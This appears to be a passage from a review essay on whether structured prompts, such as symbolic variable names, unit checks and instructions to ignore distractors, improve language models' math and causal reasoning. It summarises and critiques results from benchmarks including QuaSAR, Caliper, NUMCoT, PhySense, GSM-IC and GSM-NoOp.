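QuaSAR is meant to use symbols to separate the logic of a problem from whatever the model associates with its topic. Ranaldi and colleagues compared it with a basic chain-of-thought prompt on seven benchmarks. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first with chain-of-thought and then with QuaSAR.

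| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 84.3 → 87.4 | 74.0 → 79.1 | 78.8 → 77.5 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 94.5 → 96.5 | 86.1 → 88.2 | 85.7 → 86.2 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 90.3 → 97.0 | 84.6 → 84.9 | 77.9 → 84.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | 88.1 → 90.2 | 82.0 → 85.7 | 79.5 → 83.5 |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 41.8 → 44.6 | 22.8 → 38.2 | 30.3 → 36.2 |
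| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 50.2 → 55.4 | 41.9 → 49.2 | 39.8 → 48.2 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 84.2 → 88.9 | 80.2 → 88.0 | 64.0 → 69.0 |

QuaSAR did better in 20 of the 21 comparisons and worse only with Qwen2-72B on AQuA. The paper's introduction reports an average gain of 8% over chain-of-thought for GPT-4o, but the scores in the table show a smaller average gain of 3.8 points.

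Smaller models often did worse with QuaSAR than with chain-of-thought. On GSM8K, all four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters lost between 0.5 and 3.2 points. Qwen2-7B also lost 6.5 points on AQuA, although it gained 18 on OlympiadBench. Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that small models fail to follow the procedure from instructions alone. When they trained the same models on solutions that GPT-4o had written in the QuaSAR format, all four did better on GSM8K than after training on GPT-4o's chain-of-thought solutions. However, that result is evidence about training data rather than prompting.

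Ranaldi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with one step removed at a time. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 2.1 points without abstraction, which names the variables, by 4.2 without formalisation, which restates the problem with those names, and by 3.9 without explanation. So naming the variables seems to matter less than restating the problem with them. But the instructions for the explanation step refer back to the formalisation, so removing formalisation may also have made those instructions confusing. Removing both abstraction and formalisation lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, less than removing formalisation alone, which suggests that these differences are partly noise.

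Ranaldi and colleagues ran two further tests of whether QuaSAR makes answers less sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. In the first, they shuffled the answer options in MMLU-Redux. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8% with chain-of-thought and stayed at 90.3% with QuaSAR. In the second, they used altered problems from GSM-Symbolic. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 90.8% with chain-of-thought, but only from 96.5% to 95.3% with QuaSAR. Llama-3-70B's fell by 1.6 points with chain-of-thought and 0.6 with QuaSAR.

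Unlike in the gemma-2b results, the gap here shrinks because accuracy on the altered problems is higher, while accuracy on the originals is no worse. These results are therefore the strongest evidence so far that a naming prompt can reduce sensitivity to names and numbers. But they have no error bars. If the unaltered problems were the 100 originals, an accuracy of 96% would have a standard error of about 2 points, and GPT-4o's accuracy drops only 3.5 points less with the naming prompt.

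Another doubt is that the Llama-3-8B scores are inconsistent. In the robustness test, the model scores 60.2% with chain-of-thought and 65.3% with QuaSAR on unaltered questions. In the main results, it scores 80.4% and 77.2% on GSM8K, which puts chain-of-thought ahead instead. For GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, the scores on unaltered questions match or nearly match the main results.

Finally, QuaSAR's prompt does much more than have the model name variables. It is long, opens by telling the model that it is an expert, and calls for precision at every step, whereas the usual chain-of-thought prompt adds one short sentence. Without a control prompt of similar length, the experiment can't show that the symbols caused the gain.

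### What happens when the names mean nothing?

If symbols separate logic from associations, models might cope well with questions whose variables have neutral names. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) tested this by replacing the variable names in questions with X₁, X₂ and so on. Its main test uses CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. For example, a question might state that 30% of people who skip breakfast get a headache, compared with 20% of those who don't, and then ask whether skipping breakfast makes a headache more likely. A model can answer from the percentages or from what it has read about breakfast and headaches. With neutral names, it has only the percentages to use.

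Yu and Zhou first tested five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. On questions about the effect of an action, average accuracy fell from 61.8% with ordinary names to 54.2% with neutral ones. All five models did worse, and the 95% interval for the average drop was 6.4 to 8.8 points. Nine larger models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, lost 6.7 points on average.

The drop was largest on topics where people have strong beliefs about causes, such as vaccines (21.3 points) and smoking (12.1 points). Models did better with neutral names on a few topics, including water (8.8 points). The drop suggests that ordinary names act as a spurious cue, because a model can answer many questions about smoking correctly without using the percentages.

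Another part of CLadder already uses made-up words for the variables. Replacing these words with X₁ and X₂ barely changed average accuracy, which fits the same explanation. But two of the five models gave the same answer to at least 92% of these questions, and the other three scored close to chance. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model that is already guessing can't become much less accurate.

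The replacement also damages some questions. "Will drinking coffee increase the chance" becomes "Will X₂ coffee increase the chance", which is barely grammatical. In one printed example, X₃ replaces freckles, but the question that originally asked about freckles now asks about the wrong variable, X₂. If many questions have errors like these, part of the drop would come from bad questions rather than missing cues.

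The problem is worse in Yu and Zhou's other two benchmarks, CRASS and e-CARE, where they replaced every noun and the larger models lost about 30 and 18 points. To work out what would have happened if a glass had fallen on a pillow instead of a stone floor, one has to know what glass and pillows are. "What if X₁ had fallen on X₂?" has no answer, so a drop on such questions is weak evidence about spurious cues.

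Yu and Zhou also tested whether a structured prompt helps. Their scaffold makes the model list the causal links between variables, classify the question and write down the intervention before reasoning towards an answer. The table gives percentage accuracy on the CLadder questions about actions, first with ordinary names and then with neutral ones.

| Model | Direct question | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
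| Phi-3-mini | 62.0 → 56.2 | 52.0 → 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.2 → 52.6 | 68.0 → 59.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6 → 54.0 | 61.2 → 57.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.4 → 57.0 | 52.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.0 → 58.4 | 52.2 → 51.8 |
| Mean | 62.6 → 55.6 | 57.2 → 53.4 |

The average gap fell from 7.0 to 3.8 points, but only because accuracy dropped more with ordinary names (5.4 points) than with neutral names (2.2 points). Qwen2.5-14B has the smallest remaining gap, 0.4 points, but it scores about 52% on questions where guessing would give about 50%. Only Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B improved on both versions, and their gaps shrank by just 1.8 and 1.4 points.

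Giving the models five solved examples instead of the scaffold narrowed the average gap further, to 1.4 points. Accuracy with ordinary names again fell for three of the five models, but Qwen2.5-14B reached 72.2% with neutral names, up from 58.4% when asked directly. It is unclear what prevented this model from using the percentages, but the examples helped more than the headings did.

The models had to answer these direct questions immediately, so the results may overstate how much names matter for models that reason first. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, although about a fifth of its responses contained no usable answer.

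The QuaSAR and Caliper results can both hold, because the two methods use symbols in different places. Under QuaSAR, the model adds symbols to its response and can still read the original names in the question, whereas Caliper removes those names. It is still unclear whether a structured prompt should have the model use descriptive names or bare symbols in its own list, because none of these experiments compares them. A name like "ben_grams" keeps track of what the number means, while "x" might keep associations out.

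### Which step fails, formulation or arithmetic?

Solving a word problem takes at least two steps. The solver has to turn the text into an expression and then calculate its value. Named variables should mainly help with the first step, so how much they can help depends on how often that step goes wrong.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested the steps separately. In one of their problems, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. They posed each problem in four ways:

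- The full problem, with a number as the answer: 10.
- The calculation alone: what is 12 × (50/60)?
- The full problem, with an expression as the answer: 12 × (50/60).
- The problem with letters instead of numbers, where Weng earns $x an hour and works for y minutes, again with an expression as the answer: x × (y/60).

They gave these to Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. When the models had to answer without writing any steps, they were much better at formulating expressions than at calculating them. A model could therefore understand the problem and still give a wrong final answer.

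Chain-of-thought helped mostly with calculation. Across four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, it raised accuracy by an average of 58.7 points on the calculation alone, 17.6 on expressions with numbers and 6.7 on expressions with letters. For the two largest models, the gain on expressions with letters was only about 1 point. The models still made many formulation errors. Llama-3 8B got 45.7% of the letter expressions right, and Qwen2.5 32B got 76.8%.

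The comparison probably makes formulation look somewhat easier than it is. The model can build an expression such as 12 × (50/60) piece by piece, which lets it write down an intermediate step, whereas it has to produce the answer, 10, almost at once.

Even so, the results help explain why phi-2 needed an interpreter and gained little from the headings. They also suggest that a list of named quantities would have to improve the formulation to make a difference, because ordinary chain-of-thought already handles much of the arithmetic and has helped least with formulation. Długosz and colleagues scored only final answers, so their comparison doesn't show whether naming quantities improves the formulation.

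Cheng and colleagues also looked inside Llama-3 8B as it solved simple one-operation problems. The choice of operation appeared around layers 13 and 14, the two numbers appeared at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at layer 18. To test this, they copied the model's internal state from a problem whose answer was x − y into the same layer while the model was solving 5 + 3. Copying at the layers that hold the operation shifted the model from 8 towards 2, because it applied the copied subtraction to 5 and 3.

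So in these easy problems, the model has a representation of "subtract" that works for both letters and numbers, without a prompt that asks for named variables. But it could be choosing the operation from a single verb, since in Cheng and colleagues' examples "buys" goes with addition and "eats" with subtraction. In the flour problem, "more" could lead the model to represent addition in the same way, and it would then add 3,000 and 500 without any arithmetic error.

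## Do explicit units and conversions prevent errors?

In the flour problem, a unit check would catch 3 + 500 but not 3,000 g + 500 g. So how much a unit prompt can help depends on which mistakes unit rules can detect and how often models make them.

### What dimensional analysis can detect

Dimensional analysis is a way to check an equation without calculating its value. Each quantity gets a list of exponents, one for each base dimension. With length, mass and time as the base dimensions, in that order, a distance is (1, 0, 0) and a duration is (0, 0, 1). A speed is a length divided by a time, so it is (1, 0, −1). Three rules then determine whether an expression makes sense:

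- To multiply two quantities, add their exponents. To divide, subtract them.
- Only add, subtract or equate quantities that have the same exponents. A sum or difference keeps those exponents.
- Only take the sine, logarithm or exponential of a pure number, which is (0, 0, 0).

For example, speed times duration gives (1, 0, −1) + (0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0), which is a distance. Adding a speed to a duration breaks the second rule.

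The same rule means the check misses some errors. If a and b have the same exponents, then a + b and a − b do too, so the check can't detect a wrong sign. It also can't detect that b is the wrong quantity if the right one has the same exponents. Nor can it detect a wrong numerical factor, because multiplying by a pure number adds only zeros to the exponents. For example, kinetic energy is ½mv², but mv² has the same exponents, (2, 1, −2).

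The exponents leave out scale as well, which is why a dimension check alone would accept 503 g in the flour problem. To catch this, a checker also has to store the size of each unit, such as 1 for a gram and 1,000 for a kilogram, and require equal sizes before it allows an addition. Converting 3 kg to grams then means multiplying 3 by 1,000/1. (Celsius and Fahrenheit also have different zero points, so for them a single factor isn't enough.)

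Suppose a cyclist has ridden 5 km and her brother has ridden 8 km. She then rides on at 20 km/h for 30 minutes. How far has she ridden in total? The answer is 5 + 20 × 0.5 = 15 km. The table shows which wrong answers each check would catch.

| Mistake | Calculation | Caught by dimensions? | Caught by scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding all her numbers | 5 + 20 + 30 = 55 | yes | yes |
| Not converting the minutes | 5 + 20 × 30 = 605 | no | yes |
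| Subtracting instead of adding | 20 × 0.5 − 5 = 5 | no | no |
| Using her brother's distance | 8 + 20 × 0.5 = 18 | no | no |
| Doubling the second distance | 5 + 2 × 20 × 0.5 = 25 | no | no |

School problems often involve counts, which physics treats as pure numbers, so strict dimensional analysis does not flag adding flowers to bouquets as an error. A unit prompt can apply a stricter rule and treat "flowers" and "bouquets" as different units, as Roy and Roth did. That rule needs exceptions, because 3 apples and 2 oranges do make 5 pieces of fruit.

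This limits how well a unit check can guard against lexical cues. Words like "more" and "left" suggest adding or subtracting, and the check accepts both. The check is more useful against a model's habit of combining whatever numbers appear in the problem, because some of those combinations will break a unit rule.

### Can models convert units?

Early chat models often made mistakes when converting units. *NUMCoT* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models from that period on questions about 18 common units. The questions ranged from a single conversion, such as 856 grams to milligrams, to problems that required several, such as adding 81 days to 4 days and 387 hours. Asked directly in English, ChatGPT got 48.0% right and Llama2-7B got 18.5%. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised ChatGPT's score to 77.3% but changed the scores of the three Llama 2 models by at most 1.5 points.

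The same sentence made ChatGPT much worse at an easier task, turning English number words into digits. Its score fell from 100% without the sentence to 68% with it. Xu and colleagues suggest that a simple task gains nothing from reasoning, while a longer response leaves more room for mistakes. The models are now old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

Newer models do much better, though not equally well. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) generated 3,600 short problems and rewrote their quantities without changing the values. For example, 0.5 became 1/2, 12 became "twelve", 8230 became 8.23 × 10³, and 2 m became 200 cm. Each problem still required the answer in the original unit, so the correct answer stayed the same.

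All five systems tested were open-weight, and one was a second copy of Qwen3.5-9B with less compression. They got 96.9% to 99.6% of the original problems right. The share they got right in every version was lower, from 84.8% for Mistral Small 4 to 98.1% for GPT-OSS-20B. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after two of the changes, with 1,000 pairs of problems for each.

| System | Smaller unit | Fraction instead of decimal |
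|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.5 → 99.8 | 98.7 → 91.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (4-bit) | 99.3 → 99.7 | 98.9 → 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (8-bit) | 99.7 → 99.9 | 99.0 → 91.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7 → 97.1 | 99.3 → 99.5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 98.0 → 69.9 | 96.7 → 87.4 |

The Qwen systems had no trouble with the changed units, so a unit prompt could hardly have improved their scores on these problems. Mistral Small 4 was the exception, with 265 of its 301 wrong answers off by an exact power of ten. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, and the answer should be the total length in metres. The model wrote "11 * 330 = 3630 centimeters" and then answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3 metres.

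The prompt required a number with a unit, which didn't prevent this mistake. A dimension check would miss it too, but a scale check would catch it by comparing the final answer with the line above.

Atta-Duncan suggests that the model tends to carry the number over from the smaller unit, but this can't explain all the errors. The problems use conversion factors of 100 and 1,000, so copying a number and changing only its unit gives an answer that is off by a factor of 100 or 1,000. But 96 of the answers were off by a factor of 10, and in those cases the model may have tried to convert and used the wrong conversion factor.

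Accuracy also depended on the type of problem. With changed units, Mistral Small 4 got 98.0% right when it had to combine two volumes, but only 44.3% when it had to multiply a length by a count, as with the boards. Its median response to these problems was only 11 tokens long, barely enough for the final line, compared with 168 to 205 for the Qwen systems. A prompt that made it write out the conversion might have helped, but the models differ in many other ways, and the experiment used only one prompt.

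The boards would make a good paired test of such a prompt, because the model has to convert if their length is in centimetres but should leave the product unchanged if it is in metres.

### Scoring mistakes that look like reasoning mistakes

Scores dropped much more with scientific notation than with units, mostly because of how the answers were read. The program that read them accepted 1.494e4 but rejected 1.494 × 10^4, and the prompt didn't mention this. Before Atta-Duncan corrected for it, Mistral Small 4 scored 0.5% on these problems, and the best of the five systems scored 34.7%. After the correction, Mistral Small 4 scored 99.6%, and the lowest score was 88.6%. Most of the remaining failures for the two copies of Qwen3.5-9B were responses that reached the length limit.

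Both problems could easily distort a comparison of prompts. A structured prompt makes responses longer and may change how a model writes its numbers. Measured accuracy could then fall even though the model's reasoning was no worse, or rise because the program could read the answers more easily.

Asking the same question with its quantities written in three ways could also serve as a check, with disagreement among the answers treated as a warning. Atta-Duncan tried this on 120 problems with all five systems. Of 1,200 sets of three answers, 122 produced a warning because the answers disagreed or at least one was unreadable, but only one of these warnings pointed to a real mistake. Varying the wording instead of the numbers produced 15 warnings, all false. The systems made almost no mistakes on these problems, so there were few for either method to catch. On easy problems, at least, checking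 answers this way would mostly waste time.

### Units in tables

Real data often come in tables, where the unit may appear only in a column heading. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that could run code to answer questions about spreadsheets and similar files. It altered the tables in twelve ways that preserve the correct answer, including converting a column to a different unit and updating its label. Code can do the arithmetic, but the model still has to notice the new label and work out how it affects the calculation.

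Shi and colleagues counted how often a change made a model fail on a question it had previously answered correctly. Averaged over two datasets, the rate ranged from 9.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 37.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. These figures cover all twelve changes, so they don't show the effect of units alone. The most damaging change for every model, which didn't involve units, was adding rows, such as totals or simulated records, that the table clearly marked as not being real observations.

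Some of the failures would probably have happened without any change. A model that answers inconsistently will get some questions right by luck and then fail on the next attempt. Reordering the rows gives a rough idea of how common this is, because it should make almost no difference to a program that reads the whole table. Shi and colleagues placed row reordering in the easiest of four groups of changes and unit changes in the second-easiest. The hardest group caused 2.82 times as many failures as the easiest.

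### Continuing a solution in different units

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, changed the units in a solution rather than in the question. They had 13 models finish partial solutions to GSM8K problems. In one problem, Larry jogs for 30 minutes on each of 8 days, and the total must be given in hours. The first step of the original solution gives the total as 240 minutes. The altered version gives it as 14,400 seconds, the same duration, so a model only has to convert it to 4 hours.

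Each model continued both versions for 100 problems. The table shows how many it got right.

| Model | Original units | Changed units | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 83 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97 | 77 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 85 | 74 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 91 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87 | 80 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 100 | 93 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96 | 90 | 6 |
| Ministral 8B | 95 | 89 | 6 |
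| Llama 4 Scout | 97 | 92 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 95 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99 | 96 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Mistral Large | 97 | 96 | 1 |

Every model did worse with changed units, by 8.6 points on average. Small or older models had the two largest losses, but size doesn't fully explain the differences, since GPT-5.2 lost more than Ministral 8B.

Aravindan and Kejriwal mark only the losses of Ministral 3B and GPT-4o-mini as statistically significant, and GPT-4o-mini's only at the 90% level. But their test seems to miss clear effects. In another part of the study, they put an arithmetic mistake into the solutions, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 96% to 61%. They don't mark that drop as significant either, although with 100 problems it is far too large to be chance. Some of the smaller losses in the table may therefore also be real. For example, Qwen3 235B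 got all 100 problems right with the original units and 7 wrong with the changed ones. If the two versions were equally hard, seven differences would all go in the same direction only 1.6% of the time.

It is less clear how many of the lost points reflect confusion about units. Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that many of the questions don't specify the unit of the answer. "How long will it take?" can be answered correctly in seconds or minutes, but the answer key contains only one number. In one problem, Porche has 3 hours, her homework takes 150 minutes, and the model must work out how much time she has left for a project. The key gives 30. A model that answered "1,800 seconds" would be right but presumably lose the point.

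Other mistakes are real. In one problem, David takes 10 minutes to wash 4 windows, and the question asks how many minutes he needs for 64. The altered solution reaches 9,600 seconds. GPT-4o-mini worked out the correct answer, 160 minutes, then converted it back to seconds and answered 9600. It had written a unit next to almost every number and converted correctly, but it answered in seconds when the question asked for minutes. A prompt that only asked for units would probably not have helped, but one that made the model name the unit of the answer before it started might have.

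A model can reach a correct answer without handling the units well. On Porche's problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dismissed 10,800 seconds as incorrect, although it equals 3 hours, and started again from 180 minutes. The model may have objected to the altered solution's method, which multiplied "3 hours" by "60 minutes". A dimension check would also reject that step, because hours times minutes gives time squared. So the altered solutions were not always as valid as Aravindan and Kejriwal intended, and a model could score well by ignoring them.

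The losses, whatever their true size, measure how well models cope with a changed unit, but not whether a unit prompt protects them. None of the 13 models were told to track or check units. Neither were Atta-Duncan's systems, although they did have to put a unit on the final answer. A large loss means only that a prompt has something to improve.

### Do unit prompts help?

In 2024, Xu and colleagues tested whether supplying conversion facts prevents errors by comparing models' answers to the same questions with and without those facts. Both prompts contained four worked examples with reasoning steps, and one also included the facts that the questions required, such as how many milligrams make a gram. If the models failed because they didn't know these facts, accuracy should have risen.

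When prompts included a reminder of common conversion factors, scores on the English questions fell for all seven models, by 2.3 to 6.8 points. ChatGPT's fell from 79.7% to 76.0%. On the same questions in Chinese, three models improved and four got worse. The seven English results are not independent, since every model answered the same questions, and the researchers asked each question only once. Still, the results give no reason to think the reminder helps.

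The facts may help more when a model lacks them. On ancient Chinese mathematics problems, which use units that are now rare, adding the facts raised accuracy from 5.5% to 8.0% for ChatGPT and from 2.0% to 5.0% for ChatGLM-Turbo, but Llama2-70B stayed at zero. Knowing the units was not enough, and the models also struggled with the fractions in these problems.

A hint to use dimensional analysis is closer to what a structured prompt asks for. Physicists use the method to find formulas as well as to check them. Suppose the period of a pendulum depends on its length l, the strength of gravity g and its mass m, so that the period is proportional to lᵃgᵇmᶜ. The exponents of a period are (0, 0, 1), those of l are (1, 0, 0), those of g are (1, 0, −2) and those of m are (0, 1, 0). Matching them gives three equations:

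- Length: a + b = 0
- Mass: c = 0
- Time: −2b = 1

So b = −½ and a = ½, and the period is proportional to √(l/g). The method can't find the missing factor of 2π, which is a pure number. But it does show that the pendulum's mass makes no difference, so reasoning about dimensions can rule out a misleading cue in a case like this, where someone might expect a heavier pendulum to swing more slowly. It works because the pendulum's mass is the only quantity in the list whose dimensions include mass. If the list contained a second mass, the ratio of the two would be a pure number, and the method could no longer rule out an effect of mass.

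In *PhySense*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such hints on 380 physics problems that an expert can solve quickly with the right principle. The set has 20 problems of each of 19 kinds, three of which involve dimensional analysis. Each model answered every problem under three prompts. One contained only the problem and the required format, one added a hint about the relevant principle, and one told the model to avoid complicated calculations.

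The table shows percentage accuracy for two of these, first without the hint and then with it. Problems of the first kind contain extra terms too small to matter. In the second kind, the model must identify which terms in a physical theory remain important at large scales, which it can do by counting powers.

| Model | Extra terms | Counting powers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 → 55 | 10 → 25 |
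| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 30 → 65 | 10 → 5 |
| o4-mini-high | 80 → 70 | 15 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 → 100 | 10 → 10 |

On the problems with extra terms, the hint raised average accuracy from 59% to 73%, with large gains for DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extra instructions alone don't seem to explain these two gains, because the prompt to avoid complicated calculations brought the same models only to 40% and 25%. But each score comes from 20 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The two gains are also the best results among many comparisons. On the problems about counting powers, average accuracy was 11% with and without the hint.

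The third kind of problem asks for the dimensions of quantities inside functions such as sine and logarithm, whose arguments must be pure numbers. The hint made little difference on these problems. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 5% to 15% and o4-mini-high from 50% to 55%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 50% to 45%. Across all 380 problems, hints raised these three models' average accuracy by only 0.5 to 2.7 points. The researchers suggest that models often know which principle to use but apply it incorrectly, in which case naming the principle won't help much.

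This kind of hint also requires less of the model than the structured prompt for the flour problem. It names a method but doesn't make the model write down the unit of each quantity or convert before calculating. The models are from early 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 95% without the hint, which suggests that stronger models may need it less.

Neither comparison was designed to measure reliance on a spurious cue. The conversion questions in *NUMCoT* contain no misleading feature. The extra terms in *PhySense* come closer, since a model might include them just because they appear in the problem, but *PhySense* didn't compare each problem with a version that leaves them out. The models that gained from the hint may have learned to ignore the extra terms, or they may have become better at the underlying physics.

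## Does structure help a model ignore irrelevant information?

An extra term in a physics problem is an example of a distractor, information that does not affect the correct answer. Word problems can have distractors too. In the flour problem, suppose 200 g of Ana's 3 kg is wholemeal. Ben still has 2,500 g, but a model that tends to use every number might also subtract the 200 g and answer 2,300 g, which would pass a unit check.

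A structured prompt could help or hurt here. If the model has to list every quantity, the 200 g of wholemeal flour ends up next to the numbers that matter, and the model may be more likely to use it. If the model lists only the quantities the goal requires, it may leave the flour out.

### GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems, just before the question. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The added sentence compares the age of Claire's father 20 years ago with Jessica's age. They varied the topic, names and numbers in such sentences to create 58,052 problems, called GSM-IC.

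They tested two early OpenAI models on a sample of 4,000. The table shows the percentage accuracy of one, code-davinci-002, first on the original problems and then with a distractor added. For the last column, the model answered each problem 20 times and its most common answer counted.

| Prompt | One answer | Most common of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, one solved example | 95.0 → 72.4 | 96.0 → 88.1 |
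| Least-to-most (split into smaller questions) | 94.0 → 77.5 | 99.0 → 93.4 |
| Python program, run by an interpreter | 83.0 → 54.4 | 91.0 → 74.6 |
| "Let's think step by step", no example | 44.0 → 29.0 | 76.0 → 64.3 |

Distractors lowered accuracy more when they were on the same topic as the problem. With the chain-of-thought prompt, accuracy was 63.1% with on-topic distractors and 80.7% with off-topic ones, such as a sentence about shoe size.

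The way Shi and colleagues chose the problems may explain part of the drop in accuracy. They kept only problems whose original version at least one of their prompts had solved, and chain-of-thought scored 95% on these 100 problems but only 60.3% on a broader set from GSM8K. Some of the successes were probably luck. Voting shrank the chain-of-thought drop from 22.6 points to 7.9 without adding any structure, so a structured prompt that uses several model calls should have to beat voting.

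Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used distractors that sound relevant. In one GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The word "smaller" may have cued them to subtract. Mirzadeh and colleagues also noticed that models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

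They built these problems from the ones whose names and numbers they had already changed, so those are the fairest comparison. The table shows percentage accuracy without and with the extra clause.

| Model | Without | With | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
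| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

Some of the clauses are arguably relevant. In one problem, a customer buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and the task is to find how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The official answer, $60, ignores the donation. The o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39, as a person might, since the question presents the donation as a condition. Other mistakes are clearer. When a problem asked what Liam should pay now and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, o1-preview worked out last year's total.

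### Newer benchmarks

Models have improved a lot since 2024, but published GSM-NoOp scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Some recent studies still use much older models. For example, *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tested Llama 2 models on problems with irrelevant numbers, and found that the larger models were better at telling relevant quantities from distractors in complex problems.

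Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, argue that the distractors in older benchmarks are too easy to spot. In a GSM-IC problem about Jessica, for instance, a father is the only person irrelevant to the question. They had GPT-3.5 write distractors that fit the story, check them in four further steps and rewrite any that failed. In one of the resulting problems, Albert eats two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 each, for a total of 48 slices. The distractor is that a medium pizza has 12 slices.

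Yang and colleagues tested only Llama2-7B, whose accuracy fell from 62.0% on GSM8K to 40.2% on these problems and 56.3% on problems with an older set of distractors. They take the larger drop as a sign that their distractors are better, but faulty problems would also lower accuracy. In one rejected draft, an added gift of $2 changed the correct answer, the amount of money Betty still needed, from $5 to $3. GPT-3.5 caught that mistake, but if it missed others, correct answers to those problems would be marked wrong.

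*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) avoids this risk by building each problem from a graph. Each quantity is a node, with arrows from the quantities needed to calculate it. Tracing the arrows back from the goal identifies every quantity needed for the solution, and any other quantity is a distractor. A program can therefore add any number of distractors and check every step of an answer.

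In this benchmark, called GSM-DC, the error rate grew roughly as a power of the number of distractors. The exponent was larger for problems with more steps, so distractors did more harm in longer problems. For example, four times as many distractors would double the error rate if the exponent were 0.5, but quadruple it if the exponent were 1. Distractors led to both arithmetic mistakes and wrong choices of steps.

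*DAGGER* (2026) tested some newer models on Bengali word problems with added distractors. With five solved examples and chain-of-thought, Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. Models trained to reason at length did better but still lost 14.2 to 19.9 points. The best of them, Qwen3-8B, scored 71.4% overall. The most harmful distractors were quantities belonging to someone or something related to the subject of the question, with error rates of 46% to 94% across groups of models.

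### Does longer reasoning help?

The reasoning models in *DAGGER* wrote about five times as much as the standard ones (3,128 tokens per problem compared with roughly 600). But they also had different training, so the comparison can't show that the extra writing helped them ignore irrelevant information.

Studying the same model at different reasoning lengths is more informative, and *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) did this for reasoning models available by mid-2025. Accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high as the models reasoned for longer. The researchers then designed five tasks to find conditions under which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, and it did for some combinations of task and model. They counted a drop only if it exceeded 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Because they looked for such cases, the results show that longer reasoning can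 lower accuracy, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

One of these tasks adds irrelevant but superficially related information to simple arithmetic problems. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used it to measure Qwen3-4B-Thinking's attention to these distractors, meaning how strongly their tokens influenced the model's processing of later text. Attention to distractors was much higher in wrong answers than in right ones. This attention may have caused the mistakes, or the model may have kept attending to the distractors because its reasoning already relied on them.

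Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to bring up a distractor. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), a study of questions about images, reasoning models generally mentioned irrelevant details more often than the base models they came from. A model may mention a detail only to dismiss it, but the reasoning models also mentioned distractors more often in their wrong answers. A prompt that makes a model write about every quantity in a problem could carry the same risk.

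### Telling the model to ignore distractors

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it can ignore irrelevant information. Shi and colleagues added the sentence "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" to the prompt. This raised accuracy on GSM-IC from 72.4% to 77.8% with chain-of-thought prompting and from 77.5% to 80.6% with least-to-most prompting. A general instruction to solve school math problems made no significant difference on its own, so the gain came from the sentence about irrelevant information.

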